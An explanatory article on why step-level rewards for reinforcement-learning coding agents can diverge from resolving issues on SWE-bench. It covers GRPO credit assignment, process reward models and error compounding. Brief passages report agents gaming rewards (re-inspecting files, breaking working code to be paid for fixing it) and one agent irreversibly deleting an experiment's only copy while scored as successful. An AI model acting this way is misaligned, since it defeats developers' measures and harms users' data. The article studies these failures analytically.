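# Why Intermediate Step Rewards Can Fail to Align with Final Task Success in Agentic Coding

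## How coding agents are trained and scored

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work in a code repository. Given a bug report, it searches and reads files, edits code, runs tests and eventually submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks repeatedly and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers can reward the agent for a patch that works, but the agent may take fifty steps to produce it, and a single score at the end gives little information about which steps helped. Developers have therefore also begun to reward individual steps, but an agent can earn those rewards and still fail to fix the bug.

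### The agent loop

The model starts with the text of the issue and a description of its tools. It writes some reasoning and one action, such as a search for a function name. The software around the model, usually called a scaffold or harness, runs the action and adds the output to the model's context, and the model then writes its next action. One action together with the environment's response is a step, and the whole sequence from issue text to submitted patch is a trajectory.

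Harnesses differ mostly in their tools. SWE-agent, an early and influential harness from 2024, gave models an interface for moving through files, editing them and running tests (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering*). *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave its agent five tools: search, read a file, edit a file, run a shell command, and submit. Other harnesses offer only a command line.

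Trajectories are long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training distributes credit, cites one setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. In one training run by Cui and colleagues, 9,600 trajectories took 455,362 model turns, an average of about 47 each.

### SWE-bench and the meaning of "resolved"

Most research on coding agents uses SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez and colleagues introduced in October 2023, or one derived from it. SWE-bench draws on issues from popular Python projects on GitHub, each paired with the change that a human developer made to fix it. Each task consists of the issue text, a snapshot of the repository from before the fix, and a set of tests. The agent gets the issue text and the repository but not the tests that will decide its score, though it can run the repository's existing tests and write its own.

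The scoring tests come in two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass after the patch. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must still pass afterward, which guards against a patch that fixes one fault but causes another. According to Cui and colleagues, pass-to-pass tests typically outnumber fail-to-pass tests by a factor of ten or even a hundred. An issue counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. Otherwise the score is zero, even if only one test fails. A model's resolved rate is the share of tasks it resolves.

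The best agents now resolve nearly all of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that human experts checked and OpenAI released in August 2024. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), from the evaluation company Vals AI, ranks Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0% as of September 1, 2026, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Vals AI used a harness with only a command line, and has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have so little room to improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated July 24, reports a similar 96.0%, averaged over five trials. Most of the tasks are small, with 455 of the 500 in the difficulty bands below one hour.

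SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, announced it in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), with more varied tasks and code that models had not seen in training. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript (Center for AI Safety, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). At the launch in September 2025, Scale Labs measured 23.3% for GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1, when most top models scored above 70% on Verified. By July 2026, Anthropic was reporting 79.2% for Opus 5 and 80% for Claude Fable 5. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro Leaderboard* (2026), which collects developers' own results, showed a top score of 89.9% in November, for Claude Opus 5.5. On Scale's leaderboard, where every model runs in the same harness, the top score on September 14 was 61.5%, by Muse Spark 1.1. The gap is hard to interpret because the two lists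 cover different models as well as different harnesses. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro also both contain faulty tests, as OpenAI explained in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026).

### A bug in a date library

In an invented example task, a library for handling dates has a function `add_months`. A user files an issue reporting that adding one month to January 31 gives March 3, when it should give the last day of February. At the end of the issue, the user adds that lists of recurring monthly dates look wrong too.

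The bug is in a shared function, `clamp_day`, which should change an impossible date such as February 31 to the last day of the month. Its two callers are `add_months` and `monthly_series`, which produces the recurring dates. The task has 2 fail-to-pass tests, one for each caller, and 100 pass-to-pass tests for the rest of the library.

The correct fix is to change `clamp_day`. Adding a special case to `add_months` alone is only a partial fix. It corrects the example at the top of the issue, so an agent that checks its work by rerunning that example will see the correct output and may well submit. But the test for `monthly_series` still fails, so the patch passes only 1 of the 2 fail-to-pass tests, along with all 100 pass-to-pass tests. The issue is therefore not resolved, and the patch scores zero, the same as no patch.

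### One verdict for a whole trajectory

In reinforcement learning, the state sₜ consists of the issue text, everything the agent has done and seen by step t, and the condition of the repository, which the agent has only partly seen. The action aₜ is what the agent writes next. The agent's policy π(aₜ | sₜ) gives the probability of each possible action in a state. The return is the sum of all rewards along a trajectory, and training changes the model's weights to raise the expected return. In the simplest setup, the only reward is an outcome reward R, which is 1 if the code passes the final tests and 0 if it doesn't, so the return equals R.

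To improve the policy, training makes some actions more probable and others less. Ideally it would go by each action's advantage, which measures how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then continues as usual. A rollout is one sampled run of the policy from a given state to the end. Suppose that the agent, having just read the date issue, resolves it in 30% of its rollouts, but in 50% of those in which it opens the file with `clamp_day` next. Opening that file then has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Credit assignment is the problem of finding the advantage of every step in a trajectory when the data contain only the final R.

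Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, one of the dominant training methods for issue resolution, largely sidesteps the problem. It samples a group of trajectories for the same task, and gives trajectory i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's R) / (standard deviation of the group's R)

Every step in trajectory i then receives the same Aᵢ. The method is popular partly because it uses the group's average in place of V(s), so it doesn't need a second model to estimate V(s).

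Here is what GRPO does with four attempts at the date issue.

| Trajectory | Fail-to-pass | Pass-to-pass | R | Advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads a dozen irrelevant time-zone files, then fixes `clamp_day` | 2 of 2 | 100 of 100 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2. Opens and reads `clamp_day`, then patches `add_months` | 1 of 2 | 100 of 100 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3. Patches `add_months` straight away | 1 of 2 | 100 of 100 | 0 | −0.58 |
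| 4. Fixes `clamp_day`, then breaks another function while tidying up | 2 of 2 | 99 of 100 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean of R is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, which gives 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 for the success and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each failure. Training therefore reinforces the dozen wasted file reads in trajectory 1 as much as the edit that fixed the bug. In trajectory 4, the agent made the same edit, but training discourages it as much as the careless cleanup that spoiled the result. Zhang gives the example of a wrong tool call at turn 3, whose penalty falls equally on dozens of correct actions after it.

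GRPO's mistakes in assigning credit tend to average out over enough attempts, because useful edits appear more often in successful trajectories than in failed ones and so collect more credit than wasted reads do. The method has also been shown to train good models. But averaging out the mistakes may take many attempts, since longer trajectories have more steps that get credit or blame by accident. Each extra attempt takes another few minutes of model calls and another run of the test suite.

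If every attempt in a group fails, the agent learns nothing from their outcomes. Suppose trajectory 1 had failed too. All four values of R would be 0, so the mean would be 0 and every step would get an advantage of zero, even though one trajectory had both target tests passing. (The standard deviation would also be 0, and implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Cui and colleagues use a close relative of GRPO that compares each trajectory's reward with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. In the original example, where only trajectory 1 succeeds, this method gives it an advantage of +1 and the others −0.33, but it also gives zero when all fail.

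Groups in which every attempt fails are common on hard tasks. If an agent has a 5% chance of resolving an issue, and its attempts are independent, all four attempts in a group fail with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. With sixteen attempts the probability drops to 44%, but the group takes four times the compute. A group in which every attempt succeeds is just as useless for training, so once an agent has mastered the easy tasks, its developer needs harder ones, where all-fail groups are common again.

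### Paying for single steps

Yet a failed run leaves plenty of evidence. The harness records which files the agent opened, and someone could run the tests after each edit to see which results changed. A step reward (also called a process, dense or intermediate reward) uses evidence like this to score a single step before the final result is known. It can separate the good steps in a trajectory from the bad ones, and can differ between trajectories that all failed.

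Saving resources is another motive. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) observe that testing whether an issue has been resolved is resource-intensive, which has pushed developers towards less demanding substitutes. One system, SWE-RL, scored patches by a rule-based measure of similarity, without running any tests. Masud and colleagues recommend keeping test results as the main reward wherever tests exist, and using other signals only in support.

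Zhang counts 56 methods of credit assignment for language models published between January 2024 and July 2026, of which 35 deal at least partly with agents. Most step rewards for coding agents fall into four kinds, which differ mainly in the information they are based on.

| Kind of step reward | What it observes | What it might pay for in the date library |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based bonus | Whether the action has a valid form and runs without error | Opening any file that exists |
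| Test progress | Which scoring tests pass or fail after an edit | Patching `add_months`, which turns one of the two target tests |
| Learned or judged score | The text of the step, as read by a trained scorer or by a general language model with written criteria | A search or edit that looks sensible |
| Estimated chance of success | How often runs through this state, or an equivalent one, end in a resolved issue | Opening `clamp_day`, if runs that do so succeed more often |

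A trained scorer of single steps is called a process reward model, or PRM. Cui and colleagues, who reward test progress, criticize the other kinds of step reward. They say rule-based bonuses capture little beyond correct tool use. Model scores have no direct tie to changes in how the code behaves, and they add computation. Estimates that pool runs passing through the same state have little to pool, because two runs in a large repository seldom reach the same state. These criticisms are fair, but test-progress rewards have an obvious weakness too, since they reward the tempting partial fix, as the table shows.

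Reward hacking means earning reward without serving the purpose the reward was meant to measure. The agent need not intend this, because training makes any rewarded behaviour more frequent, whether or not the designer had it in mind. Cui and colleagues describe two examples that their design has to guard against: an agent that repeatedly inspects the same relevant file, and one that deliberately breaks working code to earn a reward for repairing it.

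A step reward can also lead an agent away from the goal in more ordinary ways. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 0.5 whenever an edit makes one of the two fail-to-pass tests pass, on top of the outcome reward of 1. A policy that always patches `add_months` receives 0.5 every time and never resolves the issue. A second policy tries to fix `clamp_day`, succeeds in one attempt out of five, and receives nothing in the other four. A successful fix makes both tests pass and resolves the issue, for a return of 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, so the second policy's average return is 0.4. Training on this reward therefore favours the policy that never succeeds. With the outcome reward alone, the averages would be 0 and 0.2, and training would favour the second policy. The step reward would also favour the second policy if it succeeded more than a quarter of the time, so the same step reward can be harmful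 for a weak agent but not for a stronger one.

The difficulty also arises outside invented libraries. SWE-Shepherd, which presents a process reward model for coding agents, reports trouble aligning step rewards with final task success. This raises the question of when higher step rewards correspond to more resolved issues.

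## How well step rewards track resolved issues

In *SWE-Shepherd*, Dihan and Khan (2026) trained a model to score a coding agent's possible actions and had the agent carry out the highest-scoring one. With this guidance, the agent took fewer steps but resolved slightly fewer issues. Its steps scored almost as high on the issues it failed to resolve as on those it resolved.

### SWE-Shepherd

Dihan and Khan built their training data from an agent's attempts at the 1,794 SWE-bench tasks outside SWE-bench Verified. They used heuristics to reward each step, based on its test results and on whether it ran without error, opened a relevant file, modified the target file, or avoided repeating earlier actions. To credit steps whose benefits came later, they added the rewards of the steps that followed, giving less weight to more distant ones. The heuristics they list do not include whether the agent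 resolved the issue.

This gave them over 15,000 labelled actions, or about eight per task. They trained the PRM, a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, to predict an action's label from the issue text, the recent history and the action itself. During a run, the PRM scores several candidate actions at each step and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. The agent's weights stay fixed, so the experiment tests the scores as a way to choose actions, not as a reward in reinforcement learning.

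Dihan and Khan compared the agent with and without guidance on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Both versions used GPT-5 mini in a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent, with a limit of 30 steps.

| | Unguided | Guided by the PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 57% | 51% |
| Average steps | 15.2 | 12.2 |
| Average cost per task | $0.029 | $0.053 |

The drop of 6 percentage points on 100 tasks is weak evidence of a real difference between the agents. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.57 × 0.43/100 + 0.51 × 0.49/100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 8. Using the same tasks for both agents can make the comparison more precise, but probably not enough to change this conclusion. If the agents' outcomes differed on only ten tasks, for example, the drop would consist of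 eight losses and two gains. A split at least that uneven would occur 11% of the time if neither agent were better.

Guidance reduced the number of steps but doubled the cost per resolved issue, from about 5 cents to 10. Each guided step cost about 2.3 times as much as an unguided one, presumably because the agent had to generate several candidate actions and the PRM had to score them. The experiment lacks a control in which the agent picks at random among the same candidates, so it's hard to know how much of any change came from the PRM's scores and how much from sampling several actions at a time.

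The average rewards are more informative than the resolved rates. They were 0.4894 on resolved tasks and 0.4818 on unresolved ones, a difference of less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dihan and Khan conclude that their reward correlates only weakly with success. They don't report how much the averages varied between tasks, which affects how weak the correlation is. If the averages were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, a randomly chosen resolved task would outscore a randomly chosen unresolved one about 52% of the time, barely above chance. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it would do so 70% of the time, but so little variation seems unlikely.

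The reward would still be unsafe to train on even if its spread were narrow. Any behavior that raised the average reward by 0.01, such as opening one more relevant file, would increase it by more than the difference in average reward between resolved and unresolved tasks.

These results don't show that step scores in general are uninformative. The PRM may have learned the heuristics badly, and Dihan and Khan don't report how accurately it predicts its labels. If the averages come from guided runs, always taking the best-scoring action may also have made the scores more similar. The averages also compare different tasks, while the PRM is meant to rank actions within a single task. Another scorer, SWE-PRM, raised the resolved rate from 40.0% to 50.6%, according to an abstract from IBM Research (2025).

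### Writing and running tests

SWE-Shepherd mixes several signals into one score, so it's impossible to tell from its results which of them tracked success. Testing looks like one of the better candidates because programmers value it and a harness can easily detect when an agent writes or runs a test.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,000 public runs in which six models each attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All six used mini-SWE-agent, whose prompt recommends testing edge cases but leaves the details to the model. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

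| Model | Issues resolved | Runs that wrote a test file | Resolved, with a test file | Resolved, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 76.1% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | 75.0% (9 of 12) | 71.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 63.3% | 66.7% (8 of 12) |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 61.3% | 42.9% (3 of 7) |
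| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 62.7% | 39.7% |
| All six | 67.5% | 72.1% | 67.0% | 68.7% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and still ranked near the top, while the two models that wrote them most often finished fourth and fifth. Within five of the six models, runs with a test file succeeded more often than runs without one. The difference was large for DeepSeek, but some of the five comparisons include only a handful of runs. Across all models combined, runs with a test file succeeded slightly less often, because GPT-5.2 is a strong model and contributes most of the runs without one.

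In runs where agents wrote test files, they executed those files an average of 6.45 times when they failed to resolve the issue and 4.82 times when they resolved it. A step reward of 0.1 per execution would therefore have given failed runs about a third more reward, on average, than successful ones. This doesn't show that running tests is harmful, because an agent has more reason to test again when its patch keeps failing, and more occasions to do so when the issue is difficult.

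To get closer to cause and effect, Chen, Peng and colleagues ran 2,000 more attempts with changed prompts. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write new test files, and told Kimi and DeepSeek not to. The models started or stopped writing them, as asked, on between 36.8% and 93.2% of tasks. The number of resolved issues barely moved:

- GPT-5.2 stayed at 359 of 500.
- Gemini 3 Pro went from 371 to 366.
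- Kimi K2 Thinking went from 317 to 304.
- DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner went from 300 to 291.

None of these changes is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because 27 newly resolved issues offset 27 newly failed ones.

DeepSeek's original runs succeeded 23 percentage points more often when they included a test file. The new prompt cut the share of tasks with a test file by about 74 points, so if test files had caused that whole difference, the resolved rate should have fallen by about 17 points, or 85 issues. It fell by 1.8 points, or 9 issues, and the largest fall within the 95% confidence interval was 5.8 points. Most of the original correlation must therefore have had another source. Perhaps some runs had already gone wrong before the agent got to writing a test.

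The experiment ran each model only once per task and prompt, and some of the original runs used a different version of the harness or a different route to the model. The confidence intervals are also wide enough to allow a real loss, of up to 6.4 points for Kimi. Agents that wrote no test files could still run the repository's existing tests or check a value from the command line, so the results concern new test files and provide little evidence about whether agents should test at all. The reduction in input tokens was clearer, at 49% for Kimi and 33% for DeepSeek.

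What the test files contained may partly explain the small effect. All five models that wrote enough test files to analyse used more statements that print values than assertions, which check a condition automatically. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 such prints and 5 assertions per resolved task. Printing a value can help an agent understand the code, but it doesn't establish that the patch is right.

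An assertion can also check the wrong thing, as when an agent tests the partial fix to the date library only on January 31. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, describe this situation by splitting the reward r into two parts:

r = r_obs + r_hid

The observable part, r_obs, is the share of the agent's tests that its code passes. The hidden part, r_hid, is the true reward minus r_obs, where the true reward depends on what the user wanted. For the partial fix, r_obs is 1 and the true reward is 0, so r_hid is −1. Running the same test again gives the agent no information about r_hid. Menet and colleagues prove a bound on how far an agent that learns from test feedback can fall short of the best solution. Part of the bound comes from ambiguity in the task description, and no amount of test feedback removes that part.

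Better tests can still help agents resolve issues. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that selects the few existing tests most relevant to an issue. Giving these tests to two agents, SWE-agent and Trae, raised the number of issues they resolved by 8.0% to 9.4% in relative terms. The repository's developers had written the tests, so an agent's misunderstanding of the issue could not have shaped them. A reward given simply for testing would be the same whether or not the test was relevant.

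### Finding the right file

Opening or editing the right file is more closely related to fixing the issue. An agent usually has to change the faulty code to repair it, and researchers can check whether it did by comparing its patch with the developers' patch.

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) reports counts for three agents on SWE-bench Verified, which give the share of issues resolved with and without a file match. A file match means that the agent changed every file that the developers changed.

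| Agent | Runs with a file match | Resolved | Runs without a file match | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 391 | 63% | 102 | 17% |
| SWE-agent | 406 | 76% | 94 | 28% |
| Prometheus | 287 | 64% | 59 | 14% |

A missing file match predicts failure better than a match predicts success. An agent's chance of success was 37 to 42 percentage points below its overall average without a match, but only 9 or 10 points above it with one. Between 59% and 67% of failed runs also had a file match and would have earned a reward for it. Majgaonkar and colleagues call finding the right file "necessary but not sufficient", but "necessary" is a little strong, because 51 of the 789 successful patches did not change all the files the developers changed.

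A more precise target doesn't necessarily make a better reward. Runs that changed all the functions that the developers changed succeeded more often, at 69% to 80%. But a bug often has more than one good fix, and only 28% to 32% of the successful patches changed all of those functions, so a reward for matching them would have missed the rest. In a comparison of systems on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of tasks, *Issue Localization via LLM-Driven Iterative Code Graph Searching* (2025) reports that the system with the best function match had a resolved rate 9.7% lower than the runner-up's.

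Agents can find the right file and still fail to resolve the issue. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified and found 55 tasks that no agent resolved. Twelve of these needed only a small change to a single file. The best agents found the right file in all twelve and edited it in ten. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the twelve failures to poor judgement about where in the program's design to intervene, with agents often fixing a symptom rather than its cause.

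One of the twelve concerns matplotlib, a plotting library. On high-resolution screens, matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution setting. Saving the figure stored the doubled value, so each cycle of saving and reloading doubled it again. The developers' three-line fix made the library store the original value. The best agent found the file that needed this fix and understood the doubling, but edited four other files to try to prevent it. The mistake resembles patching `add_months` when the fault is in `clamp_day`.

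These twelve tasks show that an agent can find the right file and still fail. They don't show how often this happens, because Mehtiyev and Assunção selected only tasks with no successful attempts. Claude Opus 5 now resolves 97% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so at least 40 of the 55 tasks have since been solved.

The usefulness of a file match as a signal depends on the agent. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) used a language model to judge where unresolved runs first went wrong. For Nemotron-3 30B, a fairly small model, 56.3% of unresolved runs failed to find the right file. Most unresolved runs by its 550B version and by Mistral Medium 3.5 found the right file and lines but then wrote a bad patch. Rewarding file-finding would therefore target the small model's main weakness but not that of the larger models. The signal may become useful again on harder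 bugs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that four coding agents changed all the necessary files only 40% to 75% of the time on bugs that need edits in several places.

Models that find more of the relevant code also seem to resolve more issues. *ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark in which human experts marked the code needed for each issue, tested four models in the same harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved 72% of the relevant files and resolved 53% of the issues, while Gemini 2.5 Pro retrieved 59% and resolved 36%. But a stronger model may be better at both searching and fixing. GPT-5 and Devstral 2 retrieved similar shares of the relevant files (68% and 66%), but GPT-5 resolved 47% of the issues and Devstral 2 resolved 40%. Devstral 2 left much more of its retrieved code unused when writing the patch.

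Experiments give better evidence than comparisons between models. *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches a repository and reports where the fault is, what caused it and how to fix it. Giving these reports to five models in two harnesses raised the resolved rate by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Reports from unrelated issues had little effect, so the gain came from the reports' content.

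The fault's location was only part of what made the reports useful. When Tamoyan and colleagues removed one part of the report at a time, removing the suggested solution hurt results the most. An agent can also find the fault sooner without fixing it more often. In one pairing of model and harness, the reports cut the tokens spent on finding the fault by two thirds but left the resolved rate at 63.0%. Reports that scored poorly for quality lowered the resolved rate on their issues from 38.5% to 31.3%.

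Tamoyan and colleagues also looked at 371 issues for which SHERLOC had identified exactly the right files. Agents resolved 82.5% of the issues where it had also located all the lines that the developers changed, and 59.9% of those where it had missed some. Locating the right lines seems to matter even when the files are right, though part of the gap may arise because simple fixes are easier both to locate and to write.

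### Necessary signals and predictive ones

A signal is necessary for success if every successful run shows it. It is predictive if knowing whether a run shows it changes the estimated chance of success by a useful amount. People easily confuse the two when they design step rewards, because the natural way to choose a reward is to look for what successful runs have in common.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at the date issue and resolves it in 50. The numbers here are invented.

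| Signal | Successful runs that show it | Failed runs that show it | Success rate when present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the file with `clamp_day` | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 51% |
| Edits `clamp_day` | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 71% |
| Passes both fail-to-pass tests | 50 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 91% |

All three signals are necessary in this example. But opening the file raises the estimated chance of success only from 50% to 51%, because nearly every failed run opens it too. A reward for opening it would average 1.00 on successful runs and 0.96 on failed ones. Adding up several such signals would give averages as close together as those in SWE-Shepherd, even if each signal marked a necessary step.

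A reward that every run earns may have no effect on training. Suppose a developer trains with GRPO and adds 0.2 to a run's total for opening the right file. If all four runs in a group open the file and one resolves the issue, the totals are 1.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The group's mean also rises by 0.2, so every advantage is the same as it would be without the added reward. The reward has an effect only when some runs open the file and others don't. This is more common with weak agents, which may well need to learn to find the file.

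Difficulty can distort a signal in another way, because agents do more of almost everything on harder tasks. In the next invented example, agents make 100 attempts at easy issues and 100 at hard ones.

| | Successful runs | Average test runs | Failed runs | Average test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy issues | 80 | 4 | 20 | 3 |
| Hard issues | 20 | 9 | 80 | 8 |
| All issues | 100 | 5 | 100 | 7 |

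At each level of difficulty, successful runs include more testing than failed ones, but across all issues combined they include less, because most successes are on easy issues, which need little testing. A similar effect could explain the difference between the 6.45 and 4.82 test runs that Chen, Peng and colleagues found.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found such a reversal in run length. Each of their 19 agents took 14% to 112% more steps when it failed than when it succeeded. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) likewise reports that successful runs tend to be shorter, and that its process measures correlate with difficulty as well as success. But when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. Penalising long runs because each agent's failures are longer might therefore discourage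 thoroughness that the same-task comparison suggests is useful. The reversal also makes it hard to count SWE-Shepherd's reduction of three steps per task as an improvement in itself.

The comparison within tasks also has a weakness, because the agents that succeed on a given task are generally the stronger ones and may differ in many other habits. Across the 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit tended to resolve more issues (rank correlation 0.68). But each agent behaved much the same way on simple and complex tasks, so a later first edit may be a sign of a stronger agent. The correlation doesn't show that a weaker agent would improve by waiting. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) found, across 143,209 runs, that agents with nearly equal success rates can have consistently different ways of working.

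Scores from a language model need a further check, because the model may have had access to the run's outcome. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026), which studied agents that write regression tests, access to the outcome changed the judges' scores, while evidence about the process barely changed them. Step scores from such a judge could correlate well with success but add little information beyond the outcome itself. The paper states that this is not an argument against using process rewards to select actions or train agents, where they have been shown to help.

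For training, what matters is how much a particular step changed the chance of resolving the issue, which is narrower than any of these correlations. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) distinguishes this effect from two things that are easier to measure: what the agent will do next and whether the task's outcome is still uncertain. In principle, a developer can estimate a step's effect by replaying the run from that point many times. In the paper's experiments, practical numbers of replays were too small to measure it.

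## How early errors spread through a long trajectory

The value of a step depends on what the agent has already concluded and changed. After an early misdiagnosis, an agent can spend the rest of its run working carefully on the wrong problem, and a scorer that rated each step separately would give most of them high scores.

### Good steps in the wrong direction

Suppose the agent working on the date library reproduces the example from the issue, gets March 3, and decides that `add_months` is at fault. The rest of the run might go like this.

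| Step | Judged by itself | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Blames `add_months` | Plausible, since that function returned the wrong date | Sends the run off course |
| 5. Reads all of `add_months` before editing | Good practice | None |
| 6. Adds a special case for short months | Clean code that does what the agent intended | Fixes one of the two target tests |
| 7. Writes a test for January 31 plus one month | Good practice | None, because it tests only the function the agent already suspected |
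| 8. Runs the new test, which passes | Success | Makes the wrong diagnosis look right |
| 9. Runs the existing tests, and all 100 pass | Success | Gives the agent another reason to stop |
| 10. Submits | Reasonable, given steps 8 and 9 | The issue is not resolved |

Only step 4 is a mistake in the ordinary sense, and the test in step 7 encodes it.

A good fix can also look bad for a while. Suppose `clamp_day` receives a month and a day but no year, so it can't tell whether February has 28 or 29 days. The proper fix adds a year argument, which both callers must then supply.

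| State of the code | Fail-to-pass tests passing | Pass-to-pass tests passing |
|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 0 of 2 | 100 of 100 |
| `clamp_day` requires a year | 0 of 2 | 60 of 100 |
| `add_months` supplies it | 1 of 2 | 85 of 100 |
| `monthly_series` supplies it | 2 of 2 | 100 of 100 |

The most important edit in this run breaks 40 working tests, so a developer who rewarded test results after every edit would penalize it.

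Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *WebCoder* when they trained an agent to build web applications. Because progress often became visible only after several edits, and meeting one requirement could break another, they gave credit to long segments of a run instead of single tool calls.

### Compounding and recovery

A simple model shows how much early errors can matter. At each step, the agent is either on track or off track. An on-track agent goes off track with probability e, and an off-track agent gets back on track with probability r.

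With no recovery, the chance of still being on track after t steps is (1 − e)ᵗ. An error rate of 2% sounds low, but over 80 steps it gives 0.98⁸⁰, or about 20%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

A model that makes an error on 2% of steps can complete tasks of about 34 steps with a 50% success rate. Halving the error rate to 1% roughly doubles that length, to about 69 steps.

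With recovery, the chance of being on track changes from one step to the next as follows:

Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)Pₜ + r(1 − Pₜ)

Over a long run, the chance of being on track settles at r / (e + r). With e at 2% and r at 20%, that is 0.20 / 0.22, or about 91%. The middle column below gives the chance of being on track after 80 steps for several recovery rates. In the last column, the agent can never undo a quarter of the errors.

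| Recovery rate per step | All errors recoverable | A quarter unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 1% | 39% | 34% |
| 5% | 72% | 55% |
| 20% | 91% | 64% |

Even a low recovery rate helps a lot. Adding 5% recovery while keeping the 2% error rate raises the figure from 20% to 72%, whereas halving the error rate to 1% without any recovery raises it to 45%. But unrecoverable errors still accumulate, however good the agent is at fixing the others.

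Version control lets a coding agent undo most edits, but not everything it does. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared a large directory holding the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. A wider audit in the same paper found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible.

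The model also assumes that the agent uses all 80 steps. A real agent decides when to stop, and one that wrongly believes it has finished gives up its remaining chances to recover. In the date example, the agent submits at step 10. An agent can also be on track at the end without having succeeded, because it may not have finished the task.

The assumption that e and r stay the same throughout the run is probably the least realistic. Sinha and colleagues make it only for illustration, and their own experiments contradict it.

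### One error makes the next more likely

Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in which annotators had marked the first mistake. In software engineering, the agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one.

Some of this difference could come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all runs have a 1% error rate and half have 20%, and steps within a run are independent. A step would then be wrong 19% of the time after an error and 9.5% after a correct step, just because errors are concentrated in the hard runs. But that difference is only twofold, while the measured one is more than thirteenfold.

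The share of correct steps after a wrong step is not a reliable recovery rate for the model, because the labels record only whether a decision was sound given what the agent knew. An agent can take steps labelled correct while still on the wrong path. In 84.1% of the failed software-engineering and computer-use runs, the last step was labelled correct. If 40.4% of steps after a wrong step are also wrong, then 59.6% are correct, but using 59.6% as the recovery rate would count all of those correct steps as recoveries and put the agent on track 95% of the time.

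The final outcome is a better measure of recovery. After a first mistake, software-engineering agents still solved the task in 72% of runs, compared with 19% for agents operating a computer through a terminal. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the environment. The software agents failed to catch the mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, but a failing test or an error message often exposed it. The researchers describe these recovery figures as directional because the samples are small.

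Other kinds of agents also correct many of their errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using desktop applications and websites and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them, often within a few steps. Recovery here means fixing the error, whether or not the agent completed the task.

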